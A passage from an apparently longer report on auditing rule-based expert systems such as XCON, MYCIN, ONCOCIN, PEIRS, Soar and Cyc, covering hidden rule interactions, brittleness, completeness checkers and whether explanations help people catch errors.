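The arrows would also help a programmer find the rules to re-check. If a new rule adds an item to working memory, the programmer should check the rules whose conditions the item fits. If it deletes an item, the programmer should check the other rules that need that item. Programmers usually keep rules with the same purpose in one file, so a programmer writing a new rule has plenty of examples to follow, but the rules it affects may be in a different file. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built a tool to draw the arrows. The tool would show which rules could interact given some set of data, but the auditor would still have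 to find out whether they did in a real case.

Rules also interact in a hidden way through conflict resolution, the policy by which the interpreter chooses among matching rules. XCON relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one rule matches all the facts that another does and more, the interpreter chooses the more specific rule. Suppose a programmer adds a rule with the same conditions as the power supply rule, plus the condition that the customer is in Japan, and a different action. For Japanese orders, the new rule acts first, and if it puts a power supply in the cabinet, the old rule will not act at all. The old rule's wording has not changed, and it contains no reference to the new rule.

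XCON was easy to extend, which made some of these interactions harder to see. In late 1980, McDermott's group added about 100 rules for customers with special requirements and left the existing rules almost unchanged. Each new rule applied when a special requirement was relevant and changed working memory to satisfy it, after which the ordinary rules ran as usual. McDermott took this as evidence that rule-based programs can grow in unplanned ways, and it did save the programmers work. But someone who studied only the ordinary rules for placing modules would not learn that, for some customers, another rule had already changed working memory.

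By 1987 XCON's own programmers had trouble reading it. Neumann, summarising the assessment by Soloway and colleagues, writes that the programmers had used various tricks over the years to force rules to act in a particular order. Some rules also applied to more than one situation, so a programmer who wanted to change one could not be sure of its original purpose. Clancey had found the same problem with MYCIN's conditions about age.

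XCON could keep performing well because its users could get errors fixed without understanding it. They reported a bad configuration, and a programmer changed or added rules until the result was right. Each repair improved the output, but a repair that used another trick or gave an old rule another purpose made the next one harder. An auditor who relied on XCON's record of good configurations would therefore have missed that the system was becoming harder to repair.

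### Writing the order down

Digital's response was RIME, a new rule language in which it began to write XCON's successor. In OPS5, programmers controlled the order of events indirectly, through extra conditions and the interpreter's preferences. RIME lets them state it. They assign each rule to a "problem space", which corresponds to a subtask such as filling a cabinet, and give that problem space a method. Neumann describes a common method in simplified form:

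1. Propose operators that might achieve the current goal.
2. Eliminate the unsuitable ones.
3. Apply an operator.
4. Evaluate the result, then either repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

RIME also supplies templates for the permitted kinds of rule, which discourages programmers from inventing tricks. A reader who finds a rule under "eliminate" knows that it excludes an option, without having to infer this from its conditions. The method resembles Soar's decision cycle, but Digital adopted it to make the program easier to maintain, not to model the mind.

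Soloway and colleagues compared XCON with its new version to assess whether the new version would be easier to maintain. Digital was still writing the new version, so they could judge its potential but not how easy it would be to maintain after seven years of changes. Neumann calls RIME a partial remedy. He thought rules were a poor way to represent this kind of knowledge because they combine facts about which configurations are valid with decisions about what to do next.

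He preferred a hierarchy of parts with separate constraints. In one of his examples, a car must weigh less than 3,000 kg. Its body weighs 1,820 kg and its frame 1,230 kg, so the program adds the two, gets 3,050 and reports a conflict. The limit is written in one place and applies whether the program chooses the body or the frame first, so an auditor can check it without knowing the order of those choices. Such a design takes a lot of work to build, though. Neumann's project to develop a general tool of this kind was planned to take 57 person-years.

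Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe XCON's maintenance as "such a nightmare" that Digital had to develop a new language. In their own system, CLASP, every rule names the operation it performs, and the programmer states how the program should choose among the methods for performing it. For example, when a driver opens a car door, one rule calls for the operation "display status". One method warns of low tyre pressure and another of low brake fluid. The programmer can tell the program to use every method that applies, so the driver sees both warnings.

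By default, CLASP applies any stated preferences, then favours the most specific methods, and finally picks the most recently defined one. An auditor can at least read this policy, but may still need to know the order in which the methods were defined. Yen and colleagues demonstrated the maintenance benefits on a simple example, which leaves open how well the approach would work with thousands of rules.

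### Numbers that depend on other rules

MYCIN's rules, unlike XCON's, had certainty factors, which created a further kind of dependence between rules. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), an online reissue of a 1980s paper by David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, distinguishes syntactic from semantic modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if people can add or remove one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if each rule also keeps its meaning regardless of which other rules are present. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that rules holding with certainty can reasonably count as semantically modular, but argue that uncertain rules rarely do.

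MYCIN's rule 543 shows why. It treats steroids as evidence for *E. coli* with a factor of 0.4. Suppose someone adds a rule that treats a weakened immune system as evidence for *E. coli*, also with a factor of 0.4. Each rule may be reasonable by itself. For a patient whose immune system is weak *because of* the steroids, MYCIN would combine them:

0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64

The patient has one risk factor, and MYCIN has counted it twice. To choose a suitable number for the new rule, its author would have to know about rule 543 and how often the two conditions occur together. An auditor would need the same information to approve either number.

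Heckerman and Horvitz show that MYCIN's method requires a strong assumption of conditional independence. Roughly, once we know whether the patient has *E. coli*, learning about the steroids must not change the probability of a weak immune system, but it obviously does. The method also severely restricts how evidence and conclusions may be connected. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that practical problems rarely meet these requirements.

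In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014, another reissue), Horvitz and Heckerman trace part of the problem to a confusion between measures of how strong a belief is and measures of how much a piece of evidence should change it. They found that MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, another medical program, both rest on an implicit assumption that such changes are modular.

Their preferred alternative is the influence diagram, a network in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. An arrow from steroids to a weak immune system would show both the program and the auditor that the two shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. This gives a weaker form of modularity, in which the auditor can check a quantity together with the few others connected to it.

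Many of XCON's rules were instructions as well as statements, which explains why its history seems to conflict with the view that rules without uncertainty are modular. "This module needs four slots" remains true whatever else is in the program, but "Put this module in the next free slot" may be right only if another rule has already placed a larger module. An auditor could check the statement alone, but would need to know what had happened earlier to check the instruction.

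### A rule base that stayed cheap to change

Changes to a growing system are not always so laborious to check. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues agree in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that new rules always affected what earlier expert systems already did. They describe ripple-down rules, which limit this effect by applying each correction only in the context of the mistake that prompted it.

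Suppose a laboratory program receives a high potassium result and advises the doctor to test the patient's kidneys. An expert notices that the sample was old, which can raise the reading, and that the right advice is to repeat the test. The expert adds this as an exception to the old rule. The program checks the exception only after the old rule has matched, so it cannot affect any other advice. The program also keeps the case that led to each rule. To write the exception, the expert must pick a feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one, such as the age of the sample.

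Pathologists used a program of this kind, PEIRS, for four years to interpret laboratory results. An expert with no programming skills added about 2,400 rules at roughly three minutes each, or about 120 hours. The time per rule stayed almost constant as the program grew. In a later version that could give several conclusions at once, a new rule might affect up to 600 stored cases, but the expert usually had to check only two or three before the rule was specific enough.

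The method also suits what experts can do. MYCIN's physicians often couldn't say why a rule was true, but someone adding a rule to PEIRS only had to say how two cases differed.

An outside auditor would still have some difficulties. To know when a rule applies, the auditor has to follow the whole chain of rules and exceptions above it. Nobody edits or deletes a rule, so mistakes stay in the program beneath their corrections. The same knowledge may appear on several branches, so if medical advice changes, someone has to correct every copy. Compton and colleagues report little repetition in practice, however. The stored cases also protect only against errors in cases like those the program has already handled. PEIRS also had an easier job than XCON. It attached a comment to a set of results, whereas XCON took about 1,000 steps to configure an order, and each step could affect later ones.

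### Short rules that take a long time to match

XCON's programmers wrote its rules themselves, but a Soar agent can add its own rules through chunking. The first worry about this was speed. An agent that learns rules to save time may spend more time matching them than they save, which researchers call the utility problem. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, divide the problem in two. A single rule may take a very long time to match, or the agent may slow down because it has so many rules.

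They illustrate the kind that takes a lot of computation with an agent that must work out whether it can get from point A to point C on a grid. One rule proposes a move to each neighbouring point, and another gives preference to the point on the right. The agent goes from A to B to C, with two moves to consider at A and three at B.

Kim and Rosenbloom used a more standard form of learning instead of chunking so that their results would apply to other systems. The learned rule omits the preference for moving right, because that preference affects how quickly the agent finds the answer but not whether the answer is correct. Under this rule, in effect, the goal is within reach if the agent is at a point next to a second point that is next to the goal.

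That is a good rule, and it applies to more situations than one that mentions moving right. But to match it, Soar has to construct all six two-step routes from A, whereas the agent originally followed only one. The difference grows quickly with distance. On an open grid where each point has four neighbours, there are about a million ten-step routes (4¹⁰), while an agent guided by preferences would consider only 40 moves.

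An auditor who read the learned rule would find it short, correct and easy to understand, but couldn't tell from its wording that it might bring the agent to a halt. For an agent that flies a simulated aircraft, a halt could matter as much as a wrong decision. Kim and Rosenbloom note that developers of real-time systems had to switch off this kind of learning unless they could guarantee a limit on the computation it required.

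An earlier remedy restricts what rules can express, so that the time needed to match a rule grows only in proportion to its length. If the language allowed each point only one "next" point, for example, the programmer would have to replace "next" with "right", "left", "up" and "down", and write separate rules for each direction. Every rule would then be quick to match, which would save the agent computing time, but an auditor would have many more rules to read, and the learned ones would apply to fewer situations.

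Kim and Rosenbloom instead changed the learning process so that it kept the information that had made the original reasoning efficient, including the preferences. They proved that using a learned rule would then never take more computation than the reasoning it replaced. Their learned rules are also somewhat more specialised, though less so than under the earlier remedy. Programmers can write their own rules as before.

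### Who could read a million rules?

Robert Doorenbos reduced the slowdown caused by having many rules. Soar compiles its rules into a network in which rules with the same conditions can share a test. If a thousand rules require an empty gripper, Soar can check the gripper once. Doorenbos increased this sharing and avoided work on irrelevant rules, which let agents learn over a million rules while matching time grew more slowly than the number of rules.

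A million rules are not necessarily too many for a computer, but a person who spent one minute on each would need more than eight working years to read them once. The rules also form about 500 billion pairs. The agent's records of how it learned the rules would be longer than the rules themselves. In the small gripper example, five rule firings produced one learned rule. At that rate, a million rules would take five million firings to produce.

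An auditor could read a random sample, which would probably reveal any common fault but would be much less useful for finding a rare one. If ten of the million rules were dangerous, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 260,000 rules.

Searching is more practical. Because the rules are explicit, a program can list every one that sends a particular command, such as firing a weapon, or every one that depends on a fact that has turned out to be wrong. This is an advantage over a system with no readable rules, but it doesn't depend on whether the rules resemble human thought. The auditor must also already know what to look for. A search for rules that mention weapons could miss others that contribute to the decision to fire, for example by classifying an aircraft as hostile.

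### Adding facts to an ACT-R model

The ACT-R models described earlier are tiny compared with XCON, and each covers a single task. They provide little evidence that an ACT-R system of XCON's size would still be easy to inspect.

A model that did a whole job would need more rules and many more facts, and under ACT-R's equations facts can affect one another even if no rule uses them together. In the pharmacist model, the word "certified" was associated only with the 25 °C limit and added 1 to that fact's activation, so the model recalled the correct limit for a certified box about four times in five.

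Now suppose a programmer adds nine other true facts about certified boxes, such as who issues the certificates and when they expire. None is a temperature limit. But "certified" now has ten associated facts, so each association's strength falls from 2 to 2 − ln(10), or −0.30. Half of that is −0.15, so the word now slightly lowers the activation of the 25 °C limit. If nothing else has changed and the model recalls one of the two limits, it will recall the wrong one, 8 °C, about six times in seven. It will then reject most certified boxes that have reached 20 °C, although they are safe.

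An auditor who re-checked only the nine new facts would find no errors, and the rules and both temperature limits would be unchanged. With 1,000 facts about certified boxes, each association would have a strength of about −4.9. A modeller could compensate by raising the starting value of 2 in the formula, but that value applies to every association in the model. The auditor would then have to re-check every decision in which the model chooses between a fact associated with the current goal and one that is not.

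## Could a reader of the rules tell where they would fail?

Even an auditor with time to read every rule and a tool to find every interaction would see only the knowledge that somebody had written down. If the vaccine program's limit were 18 °C instead of 8 °C, a pharmacist who read rule 1 would spot the mistake. The missing rule about freezing is much harder to spot, because nothing in the program refers to low temperatures.

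A system is brittle if it fails without warning on cases its builders didn't foresee. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect when they have reached their limits. He had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense.

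### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which its developers intended for blood infections and meningitis. If a doctor enters into MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumes the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills through severe diarrhoea, which drains the body of water and salts, so the urgent treatment is to replace them.

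McCarthy reports MYCIN's advice but not the reasoning behind it. If the doctor had typed HOW, the explanation facility could have shown only the rules that MYCIN used, and all of them may have been sound. The bacterium was present, it needed treatment, and tetracycline works against it. The explanation could have been faithful and entirely true without showing that the advice would let the patient die.

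An auditor might have learned more from MYCIN's vocabulary than from its rules. McCarthy lists what the program could have information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list doesn't include illness or death, so no rule could account for the chance that a patient would die before a drug had time to work. A list of terms is much shorter than a list of rules, though the auditor still has to think of what is missing.

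Testing MYCIN on the cases it was meant for would not have revealed the problem, because on those, according to McCarthy, it did as well as experts in bacterial diseases. When he asked experts whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date. Others said it wasn't close to usable, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. He expected a physician to know to treat the diarrhoea and to look elsewhere for how to do it.

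### Tabulating the combinations

A program can find some missing rules. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, which advised Stanford doctors on treating cancer patients in trials of experimental therapies. The checker first groups the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one course of chemotherapy. It lists every attribute mentioned in the conditions of those rules, then makes a table of all the combinations of their values and fills in the rules that apply to each.

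One of their tables covers the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. The rules use three attributes: whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. For patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose, the other two attributes give four combinations, and the checker flagged all four.

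| | First cycle since radiation | Any other cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **First cycle of chemotherapy** | Redundancy: rules 67 and 667 give the same dose | Gap: no rule applies |
| **Later cycle of chemotherapy** | Conflict: rules 69 and 600 give different doses | Gap: no rule applies |

The conflict is a real error. Rule 69 takes the low blood counts into account, while rule 600 gives the dose that another rule gives to patients with normal counts. ONCOCIN stops trying rules once one has set the dose, so the patient's dose would depend on which of the two it tried first. The redundancy is harmless until someone changes one rule but not the other. For each gap, the checker can write out the missing rule's conditions in English and leave the dose blank for a specialist to fill in.

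A specialist also has to decide whether a gap matters. The checker treats every combination as needing a rule, but some combinations never occur. In a later version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1984), Suwa and colleagues give pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples. They also report that the checker suggested rules that ONCOCIN's cancer specialist had overlooked, though they don't say how many. Both the specialists and the programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than the rules listed one by one.

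The checker can find only gaps that involve attributes the rules already mention, because it takes its columns from those attributes. For the vaccine program, the columns would be whether the delivery is vaccine and whether the highest temperature was above 8 °C. The frozen box would count as vaccine that stayed at or below 8 °C, which rule 3 covers, so the checker would report no gap. Somebody would have to think of freezing before adding a column for the lowest temperature, and by then they could write the missing rule themselves.

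The checker can also miss distinctions within a column. ONCOCIN's dose rules mention only cycle 1 by number, so the table groups all later cycles together. If the right dose changed at the sixth cycle, the table would not show it. Adding columns and values as a precaution soon becomes impractical, because each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, and 20 such attributes give more than a million.

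Other checkers also worked from the existing rules. Randall Davis's program TEIRESIAS compared a new MYCIN rule with earlier rules on the same subject and suggested adding conditions that were common in the earlier rules but missing from the new one. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, that also looked for unnecessary conditions and for chains of rules that led back to where they started. Such tools are good at finding places where a set of rules departs from its own pattern, but they could have missed a flaw in MYCIN's advice on cholera if that advice fitted the pattern.

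### Shortcuts without limits

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reviewed several working systems and observed that explicit knowledge often doesn't include its own limits. They put MYCIN in a class of programs that concentrate on one task and rely on ready-made tactics instead of first principles. MYCIN could link symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs, but it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. A rule that matches tetracycline to a bacterium skips those mechanisms, and its author may never have written down when that is safe.

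Bobrow and colleagues wanted the programmer and the expert to define those conditions together while building the system. A program that contained the underlying principles might work out some of the conditions itself. One such program, Sophie, reasoned from first principles about how devices behave and which part might have broken. But these programs reasoned in very small steps, which made them too slow for large practical problems. In 1986 people used them only for research. Bobrow and colleagues also advised builders to avoid any task that depended mostly on common sense, which they called a tar pit.

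### Cyc

Doug Lenat launched Cyc in 1984 to overcome brittleness by writing down the common sense that people bring to any job. In *Evaluating CYC*, Ernest Davis (2016) describes it as the largest and best-known attempt to encode such knowledge by hand.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the staff decided what to write. They examined random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Suppose a sentence mentions leading a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Readers know that the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would record this in formal logic as generally as they could, for example as "animals have heads". If a new statement seemed to contradict an old one, a tool flagged it, and the staff usually assigned the two to different contexts. Cyc can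 therefore return the names of several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and return none for the real world.

By 2023 the staff had spent about 2,000 person-years on Cyc and had written tens of millions of statements. That is far too many for an auditor to read, so in practice an auditor would read the reasoning behind particular answers. Lenat and Marcus illustrate it with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The argument runs roughly as follows:

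1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so this person loves her.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she has walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

Cyc provides a trace of this kind for each argument, with the source of every fact and rule in it. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that could connect a genetic mutation to a patient's disease. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D. Besides reading the chain, researchers could test it by checking patient records for the raised vitamin D.

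An omission is as hard to see in these traces as in MYCIN's. Suppose the girl takes her first step at the top of a staircase. Each premise is still true in general, and the trace contains nothing about stairs. Cyc looks for arguments both for and against a conclusion and prefers the more specific ones, so it might conclude that the parent is alarmed, but only if someone has given it the relevant knowledge about stairs and toddlers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project at the clinic, which used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies and was meant to give clear reasons for each choice. A doctor could use those reasons to check the patients Cyc selected, but would have no trace for a suitable patient it overlooked.

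Long arguments are also risky to audit one step at a time, because nearly all of Cyc's statements are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time, so an auditor who approved every step could easily approve a wrong conclusion.

An auditor also can't assume a conclusion is sound because Cyc finds no objection to it. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning methods, each with limited time. Its general method, which could in principle work on any question, was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the staff switched it off about ten years before Lenat and Marcus wrote. Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Still, Cyc may find no objection because it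 lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it failed to connect the pieces in time.

Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, and they propose combining systems like it with language models. They say a trustworthy AI should have a good model of what it does and doesn't know, but they don't report how often Cyc detects that a question is outside its knowledge.

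Opinions of Cyc differ. Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, acknowledges that many who know about it consider it a failure, but credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it. The essayist Yuxi Liu, in a harsher obituary for the project, puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that it ever achieved general intelligence.

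*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside its own company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. That secrecy also limits an audit, because even if Cyc's traces are complete, outsiders have had little chance to find out where its knowledge runs out. Lenat had set out to fix the failures that happen when a system reaches that point.

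### Noticing that a case is odd

Conjecture hopes that long experience of people will help auditors. For that to work, a human-like system should fail roughly as people do. MYCIN's rules contained associations that physicians used, but it would have treated a cholera patient with tetracycline and nothing else, which few physicians would do. Knowing how physicians go wrong would not have helped anyone predict this mistake.

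MYCIN's developers did not copy the physicians' ability to notice an unusual case. According to Bobrow and colleagues, experts use specialised shortcuts in common cases and go back to fundamentals in difficult and unusual ones, and doctors refer a patient to another specialist when a problem reaches the limits of their knowledge. Both require noticing that the case is unusual. These observations come from experience rather than measurement, and people miss odd cases too. But a pharmacist who saw ice on the vials would probably stop and ask, even if nobody had given them a rule about ice.

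MYCIN had little chance of picking up such a clue, because it chose the questions and the doctor could answer only in single words or standard phrases. If no rule used the patient's diarrhoea, MYCIN would not ask about it and the doctor could not mention it. Soar comes closer to signalling a gap in its rules, because an agent reaches an impasse when no rule proposes anything. But there is no such impasse when a rule that is too general matches, as rule 3 of the vaccine program matches the frozen box.

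Lenat and Marcus criticised language models for mistakes that no person would make. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. The cholera advice is just as strange, and a doctor could read every rule in the program that produced it.

### Refusing cases outside a declared scope

A program can be useful without common sense. Lenat and Marcus point out that calculators and calendars have almost none of the abilities they want in a trustworthy AI, yet people manage well with these tools because they understand what to trust them with. The builders of a narrow system could likewise declare which cases it covers and make it refuse the rest, so that users would not have to notice every odd case on their own.

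MYCIN already had a crude way of rejecting some cases. It displayed "unrecognized response" when a doctor named a bacterium it had no entry for, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. But this checked only whether the name was in MYCIN's vocabulary, not whether the program could handle the case competently. The cholera bacterium's name was in the vocabulary, so MYCIN went ahead when a doctor entered it.

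MYCIN asked where the infection was, so a better test would have been to end the consultation if the answer was "intestines". That rule would have caught McCarthy's case, and MYCIN could have applied it because it depends on a fact the program already had. "Refuse if the patient may die before the drug works" describes the danger more accurately, but MYCIN had no terms to express it.

The program also has to refuse when a fact it needs is missing, such as when a vaccine box arrives with a dead temperature logger. The rule for refusing has to come before any rule that would accept the case.

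A refusal rule does not protect against gaps inside the scope. The frozen box is a vaccine delivery with a complete log, so it fits any reasonable description of what the program is for. A patient with meningitis who also has cholera might pass a check on the site of the infection. Still, a declared scope reduces the auditor's work. The auditor can test whether the program refuses cases just outside the boundary, and has to look for missing rules only among the cases it accepts. If the scope is narrow enough, a specialist may be able to review every entry in tables like ONCOCIN's.

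Somebody also has to handle the cases a system refuses. Xerox built Pride, a system to help engineers design the paper path inside copiers, and assumed it would always lack some design knowledge. When a design broke one of its constraints and its stored advice didn't solve the problem, Pride prompted the engineer for guidance. This suits an engineer at a desk better than a simulated pilot in the middle of an interception, and it works only for constraints that somebody has written down.

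Owners tend to widen the scope of a successful program. Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital had added roughly 2,500 rules to the original version of XCON by 1986. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and another 15% extended the program's job to tasks such as laying out cables. Any statement of scope written for the original version would have been wrong after those additions, and someone would have had to revise it and test the program's limits again.

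## Do readable reasons help people find errors?

Suppose a pharmacy manager asks why the vaccine program accepted the frozen box. The answer is that the box contained vaccine and its highest temperature, 3 °C, was within the limit. The manager may like this explanation because it is short and clear, and so accept the box. It could also help them correctly predict that the program will accept a box that peaks at 5 °C. None of this would help them notice that the vaccine had frozen.

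Liking an explanation, accepting advice, predicting a system and catching its mistakes are different things, so a study that measures one may reveal little about the others. An auditor mainly needs to catch mistakes. Southwick, whose review covered the expert systems that copied MYCIN's WHY and HOW, warned that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information to refute it. Southwick proposed judging explanations by whether users could act on a conclusion or refute it.

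### From a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

TEIRESIAS, the program that compared new MYCIN rules with older ones, could also help an expert trace a wrong diagnosis to its source. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a whole session. MYCIN has identified *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search and begins with *Pseudomonas*.

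| TEIRESIAS displays | The expert replies |
|---|---|
| Rule 184, which suggested *Pseudomonas* (0.3) because the organism's category was unknown and its shape, staining and use of oxygen fitted | The rule is correct, but MYCIN should have known the category, so the rule should not have applied |
| A question about which category it should have been | Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria |
| Rules 116 and 50, which could have established that category, with the condition that made each one fail | Both rules are correct, and both were right to fail |
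| A question about whether a rule is missing | Yes |

The expert at first knew only that the diagnosis was wrong, and now knows that MYCIN needs a rule that places this patient's organism in that family. Davis thought a doctor could supply such a rule much more easily than say what a program should know about blood infections.

The expert types a rule with two conditions, one about the type of infection and one about where the sample came from. TEIRESIAS misreads them as four conditions and displays its version in English, which the expert corrects. It then reports that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add this condition, and TEIRESIAS fills in "the gut", the entry site for this patient. When it reruns the case, all three errors are gone. MYCIN now has the category, so rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule uses the category to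 suggest the two missing bacteria.

The rerun shows that the new rule works for this patient, but not whether it should apply only to infections from the gut or whether it worsens the advice for other patients. Davis acknowledged that it was difficult to work out how a new rule affects all the other rules, and that he had considered the problem only briefly. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in their account of the project, MYCIN's developers tested for such effects with a library of old cases. They ran many of these cases overnight after changing the rules and recorded any differences in the advice.

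Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, which he chose because the repair would demonstrate many of the program's features. TEIRESIAS also addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis", so the person searching for the missing rule apparently knew what it was. The session is a real trace of a working tool, but it doesn't show how often a physician using the tool would find an unknown fault. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS. The developers still considered the experiment highly successful because it had shown that correcting a program in the context of one case focuses an expert's attention. They reused much of the code in EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for building expert systems on other subjects. Neither Davis nor *Knowledge Engineering* reports how many faults experts found with TEIRESIAS or how many they would have found without it.

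The session also starts after the expert has noticed that the diagnosis is wrong, which is the hardest part of many audits. The readable rules did not reveal the error, though they were valuable in helping the expert find its cause. Someone who had accepted *Pseudomonas* would have had no reason to look at rule 184, and might have approved it even if they had looked, since the expert did.

TEIRESIAS had one feature for people who had not noticed anything wrong. An expert could ask it to list the subjects on which its rules were weakest, such as a bacterium that only two rules could identify. An auditor could use the list to decide where to look first. But Davis pointed out that three or four rules may be enough for one subject and a hundred too few for another, and the program could not determine how many each subject needed.

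### What doctors wanted and what the evaluators saw

Physicians did want advisory programs to explain their decisions. For *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. They rated 15 possible requirements for an advisory program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, averaging 1.42. Simulating a physician's thought processes ranked seventh, at 0.64, and never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe took the low score to mean that physicians would accept a program as accurate as a human expert and did not expect perfection.

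These are opinions about programs in general. Almost half of the physicians had no experience with computers, and the survey did not ask them to use an explanation to check any advice. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". That makes sense if the goal is to get doctors to use a good program, but a persuasive explanation of bad advice can make errors harder for an auditor to find.

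MYCIN's developers tested the quality of its advice separately. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter in their account, describes two early studies in which specialists approved about 75% of the advice. In one, five Stanford specialists read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice, and complained that these didn't give them an adequate feel for the patients. They also knew they were assessing a computer, and there were signs that they judged it differently, and perhaps more strictly, than they would have judged a colleague. Nobody knew whether 75% was a poor score or about the best that any specialist could expect for their own advice.

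The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis with those of five faculty specialists, three less senior doctors and students, and the physicians who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the medical student. MYCIN also never failed to treat an organism that the available drugs could treat.

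MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and the test covered only ten cases. The test is still good evidence that MYCIN's advice on meningitis was about as good as a specialist's. The evaluators saw only the prescriptions, though, so it is not evidence about explanations. Researchers could run the same test on a program whose workings nobody understood.

The ratings also show how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four evaluators would have added a second drug, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. To measure whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers need tasks where they can tell which answer is right.

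### Explanations that persuade

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) describes an experiment in which explanations made a simulated expert system's advice more acceptable to the 20 practising auditors who evaluated it. The system performed auditing tasks and could give three kinds of explanation. A trace gave the steps behind a conclusion, as MYCIN's HOW command did. A justification gave the grounds for a step, such as, in a medical system, the fact that tetracycline stains children's teeth. A strategic explanation described the overall plan, as NEOMYCIN's did. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

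It helps that the participants were professionals, though there were only 20 of them. But the experiment measured how far explanations moved the auditors towards the system's conclusions, which is an improvement if those conclusions are right but dangerous if they are wrong. Ye and Johnson expect the same effect in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields are also least likely to discover that a convincing justification is false, as the medical students' explanation about bacteria and glucose was.

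*Explanations from intelligent systems*, a broader review by Gregor and Benbasat, is more encouraging. They brought together the experiments available in 1999, mostly on knowledge-based systems, and concluded that suitably designed explanations improve users' performance and learning as well as their opinion of a system.

People can perform better without catching more mistakes, though. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person working alone is right in 70. If the program's explanations persuade that person to accept all its recommendations, their score rises from 70 to 90, but they catch none of its ten mistakes. Researchers have to count those ten cases separately to learn whether the explanations would help an auditor.

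Gregor and Benbasat also found that explanations matter to people when they notice an anomaly, want to learn, or need specific knowledge to do their part of the work. People tend not to use explanations that take too much effort to get. A user who sees nothing odd about a wrong answer may therefore never type WHY. Gregor and Benbasat recommend displaying explanations automatically where they wouldn't get in the way. That would reach users who wouldn't have asked, but it would also give them more to read.

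### Apartments with too many bathrooms

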